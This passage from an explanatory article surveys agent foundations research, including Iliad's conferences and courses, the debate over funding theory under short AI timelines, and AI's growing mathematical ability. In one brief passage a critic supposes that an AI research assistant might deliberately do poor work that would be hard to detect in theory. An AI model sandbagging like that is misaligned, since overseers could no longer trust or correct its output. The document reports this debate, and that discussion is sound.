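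The theory has also moved a little closer to agents. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act by trial and reward. It replaces loss with regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best possible policy. The formula then predicts that training will go in stages, from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. The theory describes how a policy develops, but not what goals it has, if any.

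For now, agent foundations and singular learning theory share an outlook and a venue more than results. Both measure complexity in bits, but singular learning theory counts the bits needed to specify a network's weights, while condensation counts the bits someone has to look up to answer a question. The theorems on natural latents and condensation do not involve λ, and the bracket experiments do not depend on any definition of an agent.

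### Later meetings and Demski's account

Agent foundations also has its own smaller meeting at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* invited 30 to 40 people for 3 to 7 March 2025. Its long list of possible topics included decision theory, logical inductors, infra-Bayesian learning and natural abstraction, but not singular learning theory. Many of the topics were familiar from MIRI.

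Demski gave a talk there, roughly the one he had been giving for a year, and afterwards talked to Garrabrant. They had discussed similar ideas before, but this time the ideas seemed directly relevant to Demski's own research. In an essay later in 2025, he wrote that his colleagues' work had been drifting apart for a decade, as each followed their own sense of what counted as progress, but had seemed to be coming together since the spring. He had admired Garrabrant's finite factored sets and Cartesian frames from a distance, and now he wanted to use them. Eisenstat's paper on condensation had made him want to use Wentworth's natural abstractions as well.

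Demski and Eisenstat each wrote a paper for the 2025 ILIAD conference that builds on an algebra of random variables. Demski's algebra borrows from factored sets, but he came to think Eisenstat's was the better choice and wanted to redo his own work using it. He hoped to describe agents and the reasons for choosing one ontology over another in a single framework.

Demski presented this as his own impression and said that others might not share it. He had also developed Garrabrant's idea differently from how Garrabrant meant it. One of ILIAD's organisers replied that they had started the conference because they already sensed more common ground than people assumed, so the organiser was not neutral. Another reader also sensed common ground among condensation, natural latents and several other theories, but could not say what they had in common.

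Some of the convergence is visible in the work itself. The 2026 result connects two of the programmes mathematically by deriving the agreement between natural latents from Eisenstat's theorem. Factored space models, the successor to finite factored sets, led Garrabrant and colleagues to ask how descriptions at different levels of detail fit together, a question Wentworth had reached from physics. One of their co-authors, Leon Lang, had helped write the 2023 critique of Wentworth's theorems. All of this convergence is within agent foundations, and Demski's account does not include singular learning theory.

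The 2025 conference, ILIAD 2: ODYSSEY, was planned for 25 to 29 August in Berkeley, again with more than 100 people. ILIAD's announcement (2025) listed Garrabrant, Murfet, Hoogland and Crutchfield among the confirmed attendees, and added topics such as debate between AI systems as a safety method. The organisers also wanted a place to publish long-term mathematical work on alignment, because they thought it fit poorly in academic journals and got little careful review on internet forums.

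The organisers' first attempt, the proceedings of the 2024 conference, contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months. According to ILIAD (2025), they had randomly assigned reviews to people who had submitted papers, so many reviewed work outside their expertise. For ODYSSEY, the organisers aimed to finish within two months and planned to pay about $200 for a useful review. A reviewer would also write a second abstract for each accepted paper to help readers decide whether to read it.

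The conferences now belong to an organisation called Iliad, which describes itself as an umbrella for applied mathematics in AI alignment. Iliad also took on the Carnegie Mellon meeting, which is devoted to agent foundations. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, by Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025), set the next one for 2 to 6 March 2026, again for about 35 people, and this time the topics included learning theory. The general conference has been growing, and its organisers planned for 150 to 200 people at the third ILIAD, from 3 to 7 August 2026 in Berkeley.

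### Training new researchers

In 2026 Iliad also began to teach. Its Intensive is a full-time course of about a month, and its Fellowship offers roughly three months of mentored research. According to Iliad's *Announcement*, both developed from a pilot residency that Iliad had run with PIBBSS, a programme for research on intelligent behaviour. The first Intensive, held in London in April, admitted 16 of 40 applicants. Iliad mainly looks for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science.

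The April course had 20 modules, one for each day. One covered agent foundations and another singular learning theory. A few others, such as "Abstractions and Latents" and a day on idealised agents, were close to the work of MIRI's former team or of Wentworth. Most of the rest covered alignment more broadly, including deep learning, interpretability, debate, and backdoors hidden in models, so the course could prepare a student well for research on trained networks.

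Iliad scheduled four more Intensives between August and November and a Fellowship starting in September. It then added three Fellowship cohorts, starting in October, November and December. Iliad (2026) gave short timelines as the reason, arguing that new people should enter the field sooner if little time is left. MIRI had also cited short timelines when it ended its agent foundations team.

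## The dispute over whether agent foundations is worth funding

MIRI and Iliad drew opposite conclusions from short timelines. Which was right depends partly on whether a theory is still useful if it isn't finished in time.

### Whether unfinished theory keeps its value

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argued that an unfinished theory can still be useful because an AI may be able to continue it. People will have to tell the first AIs that do research what to work on, and a partly developed theory lets them ask for something specific. For example, they could ask an AI to extend Eisenstat's theorem about shared concepts to minds with limited computing power, instead of just asking it to make AI safe. Without such theories, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment. Nesov thinks this matters for agent foundations in particular, because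 research on interpreting or controlling today's language models is more likely to produce useful results soon anyway.

A commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, agreed that half a paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still make such work about ten times less useful. The work takes time away from testing existing models and from policy. The theory may also be wrong, in which case handing it to an AI could entrench a bad idea. Charbel-Raphaël suspected motivated reasoning too, since theorists would naturally look for an argument that lets them continue.

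The tenfold figure, even if right, applies only if timelines are short. David Manheim replied to Nesov that superintelligence could still be a long way off after AI reaches roughly human level, and that people often treat their most likely scenario as certain. For someone who is 80% confident in short timelines and accepts the tenfold cut, the work is worth 28% of what it would be worth with plenty of time, a large loss but much less than tenfold. The work may still be a poor use of money if policy work is worth more.

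Nikola Jurkovic argued that an AI will only continue a line of research if someone lets it, and that if the heads of AI companies make that decision, an agenda they don't respect will get nothing, so theorists should work on their credibility. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that no company has a lasting lead and at least one will probably keep selling access to its models. Outside researchers could then run the models themselves, so they should learn to use them well. Lucas Teixeira, research director of PIBBSS, answered that companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their strongest models altogether, and that if progress accelerates, even a 90-day delay could leave outsiders far behind.

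Ruthenis's worry now looks reasonable. Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit founded in June 2026, expects some of the strongest models to remain unavailable to most people for long periods. This is one of its reasons for being large, since a large organisation can more easily afford the security that companies may demand before sharing those models.

### Whether AI can do the work

AI can now do serious mathematics. In 2026 it disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Resolution's agents have also produced a computer-checked proof of resolution of singularities, the geometry theorem on which Watanabe built singular learning theory. According to Jack Clark's *Import AI 478* (2026), the proof took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000, and came to some 600,000 lines of code for the proof checker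 Lean. A researcher first worked with agents on a 112-page plan that closely followed the existing literature.

In both cases people already knew what they wanted to settle. In agent foundations, much of the difficulty is in finding the right definitions. The exact version of the natural latents theorem is easy to prove briefly once someone has thought of requiring both mediation and redundancy. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and wrote at its launch that AI did not yet match the best human researchers in this kind of judgment.

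Tests of AI on machine learning research come somewhat closer to this problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, by David Owen and Lynette Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which recent models tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had just published and the models had never seen. The human method has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The best AI attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time.

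In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and a similar budget, and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Definitions are probably harder still, because a better training method at least gets a higher score. These results may soon be out of date, though. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

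In a March 2026 LessWrong discussion, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a researcher who works with Lorell (evidently Wentworth) wrote that Lorell tries to hand something to a language model at least once a day. The researcher found the models most useful as "Google Search Plus Plus", for finding known facts relevant to a problem. They could sometimes combine a few such facts into a technical but conceptually simple proof. On anything new they were almost always useless, because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense. According to a later reply, two stronger models released since then, Fable and Sol, were better at what earlier models could already do, but it was too early to say whether they could help with new theory. AI had dramatically sped up the pair's coding even before those models were released.

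Wentworth and Lorell can recognise the nonsense because they know the subject well. Someone with less experience might accept it, and an AI that produced a hundred plausible theories a day would then be worse than one that produced none. Human research could remain useful even if AI eventually does most of the work, because it trains people who can judge the results. Resolution also considers it essential to distinguish real progress from apparent progress, and plans to check AI's work with proofs and experiments. A correct proof can rule out logical errors, but it doesn't show that the definitions describe anything important about real agents.

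One of Nesov's critics objected that the AI people want as a research assistant would itself be untrustworthy. It might do poor work on purpose, which people would presumably find harder to notice in a theory than in code, which they can at least run and test.

### What a pause would change

MIRI campaigns for a halt in AI development but doesn't fund the theory, even though a halt would give theorists much more time. A MIRI staff member replied in 2024 that the leadership had too little hope in the work. That makes the position consistent but doesn't explain why hope was low. One possible reason is Soares and Yudkowsky's view that people should first become smarter. If they are right, even a long halt would not be enough for today's researchers.

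Ryan Kidd of MATS is more hopeful. In the discussion under *Why I funded PIBBSS* (Kidd, 2024), he named two situations in which agent foundations seemed most useful. In one, AI progress stalls and people have time to design a highly reliable agent from first principles. In the other, researchers build AI systems good enough to help with alignment, governments impose a moratorium on superintelligence, and the systems then work on aligning it. The systems might build on existing agent foundations work, which would also help their human supervisors evaluate their output.

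A commenter considered the moratorium scenario the best argument for the field, but thought it was a reason to wait. The commenter argued that people could start the slow projects if a moratorium suddenly gave them more time, and until then should work on things that might help in the critical period. The commenter was also unsure how much human expertise would help in supervising AI. They thought it would help more if the AI mainly had to work out the consequences of ideas people already understood than if the problem required a series of new concepts, each further from what people knew.

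Waiting has a drawback, however, because researchers take a long time to train. Kidd wrote that people who can connect exploratory theory with experiments often need years to develop, and that an ideal training programme for them would last 12 to 24 months. If the field closed now, a moratorium might be well under way before anyone was ready to supervise an AI's theoretical work. This is a good argument for keeping some experienced people and training others, but a weaker one for a large expansion, at least before a moratorium looks likely.

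Some agent foundations researchers accept much of the case against their field. Jeremy Gillen, who now works with several former members of MIRI's team, thinks their research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying it should generally take priority over technical safety work. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, he still sees value in continuing to "chip away" at the knowledge alignment would need.

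A pause may also be easier to arrange than it sounds. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, said in an interview summarised by Tom Reed that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be able to slow frontier AI development substantially.

### How to judge progress without experiments

Even if they had decades, researchers would need some way to tell whether a theory was heading in the right direction. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair describes the field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science, because it studies something in the real world using almost entirely mathematical or philosophical methods. Altair spends the day reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt that the next step was to run an experiment.

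Altair's reason is that these powerful agents don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for an experiment. People already know the basic rules such agents would follow, including the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, but they don't understand what follows from those rules. Altair compares this with the theory of computation, much of which people worked out before they had modern computers. Once they had a good definition of computation, they could prove important results about any computer, whatever it was made of.

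One critic, an outsider to AI safety, thought this comparison assumed the conclusion. Computation turned out to have a simple mathematical description, but many other familiar ideas did not, and nobody knows which group agency belongs to. The critic added that elegant theories generally don't turn out to be useful. People remember the pure mathematics that later found an application and forget the far larger amount that never did. Altair had also written that Alan Turing's 1936 paper was an attempt to build better computers, and another commenter pointed out that it answered a problem in pure mathematics. Altair was not confident about the history and welcomed the correction.

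A defender replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that thinking alone has produced some of science's most important concepts, including Einstein's account of simultaneity and Szilard's analysis of Maxwell's demon. The critic answered that this kind of thinking succeeded because scientists later tested the ideas and threw out the ones that failed. Altair said agent foundations would also get to the point of testing its ideas. After a little over three years of work, Altair did not yet have a theory with strong claims to test, and producing one might take a few more years.

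That answer is fair for a single project, but a funder can't distinguish a theory that needs more time from one that will never work. The critic also asked why researchers don't start with the agents they already have. Humans pursue goals at least some of the time, and anyone can run cheap experiments on current AI models. A theory that explained nothing about either would be a strange guide to the first very powerful AI. In the post, Altair says that existing models do not show the phenomenon in question. But when another commenter compared the field to string theory, Altair replied that the aim was a theory of agency that could make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. If so, researchers should eventually be able to test the theory on today's models.

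One mathematician in the discussion gave an example of such a test. The mathematician had predicted that language models would approximate Solomonoff induction reasonably well without special training, and apparently they do. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. The mathematician called the evidence very loose, and it concerns how models learn more than how they pursue goals.

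PIBBSS had similar arguments about its own research. Nora Ammann, who co-founded it and led it until June 2024, was not entirely happy with its results after two years. She had seen many appealing theories come to nothing because the researchers had no experiments to guide them. She still wanted ambitious theory, but tested regularly against real systems. Teixeira agreed, and preferred quick experiments on current models. Adam Scholl doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had depended on such quick experiments. Teixeira replied that Carnot and Shannon must have benefited from the engineering of their day.

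This criticism applies less to natural latents than to Altair's work. Wentworth's hypothesis implies that different networks should form many of the same concepts, which researchers can check. But Altair's critic noted that Wentworth's attempt to turn the theory quickly into a practical product had failed. Wentworth had written two years earlier that fast progress in theory but slow progress in practice could be a warning sign.

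### Where the money has gone

Agent foundations has mostly been a small field funded by small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two grantmakers that support AI safety, have funded work on natural latents. The Carnegie Mellon meetings were planned for about 35 people, which gives a rough idea of how many researchers are involved.

Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000 in 2024, partly because large AI safety funders had been moving away from agent foundations and interpretability. He admitted he didn't really know how to evaluate such speculative research and would rather rely on experts. Funders who feel the same way have to rely partly on people whose own work depends on the grants.

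Some AI companies also think outside theoretical research is worth funding. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research around the world, including work in computational complexity and game theory. OpenAI argued that foundational and conceptual work outside the companies would become especially important if the dominant methods stopped working as AI grew more capable.

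Several of Resolution's founders, including Irving, came from the UK AI Security Institute team that ran this fund. Others, including Murfet and Hoogland, came from Timaeus. They launched the organisation in June 2026 under the name Sequent, hoping to raise $100 million to $150 million and employ the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. They are betting that theory and automation will help each other, because AI can speed up research and theory can help people decide which of the AI's results to believe.

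In July, Pirate Wires (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, had committed $160 million to Resolution. According to Resolution, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving calls this its largest AI safety grant ever.

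Agent foundations is part of Resolution's agenda. The launch post lists it under game theory, among several areas the founders were excited about, but commits to covering only some of them at first. It also suggests that people could apply ideas from agent foundations to current language models sooner than the field's long-term aims imply. Resolution has since set up an agent foundations team of Gillen, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, which reunites three former MIRI researchers. Their first projects are a theory of concepts based on condensation, work on trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory.

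Most of the $160 million will presumably go elsewhere, because five researchers are a small part of the planned staff and Resolution also has to pay for a great deal of computing. Its announcement does not break down the grant by research area. The grant is mainly evidence that a major funder now believes in alignment theory assisted by AI, and only weak evidence of what that funder thinks of agent foundations.

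Gillen's team joined Resolution partly to find out whether AI can speed up the team's research, and Gillen isn't sure how much it will help. He had also worried that Resolution's work on automation might make AI more capable in general and leave less time for alignment. His best guess is that it will avoid this, but he says joining does not mean the team endorses everything else Resolution does.

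Resolution does not currently plan to recruit people who need a lot of mentoring, and acknowledges that hiring many experienced researchers could leave fewer opportunities for beginners elsewhere. The agent foundations team intends to hire a few more experienced people first, then interns and junior researchers.
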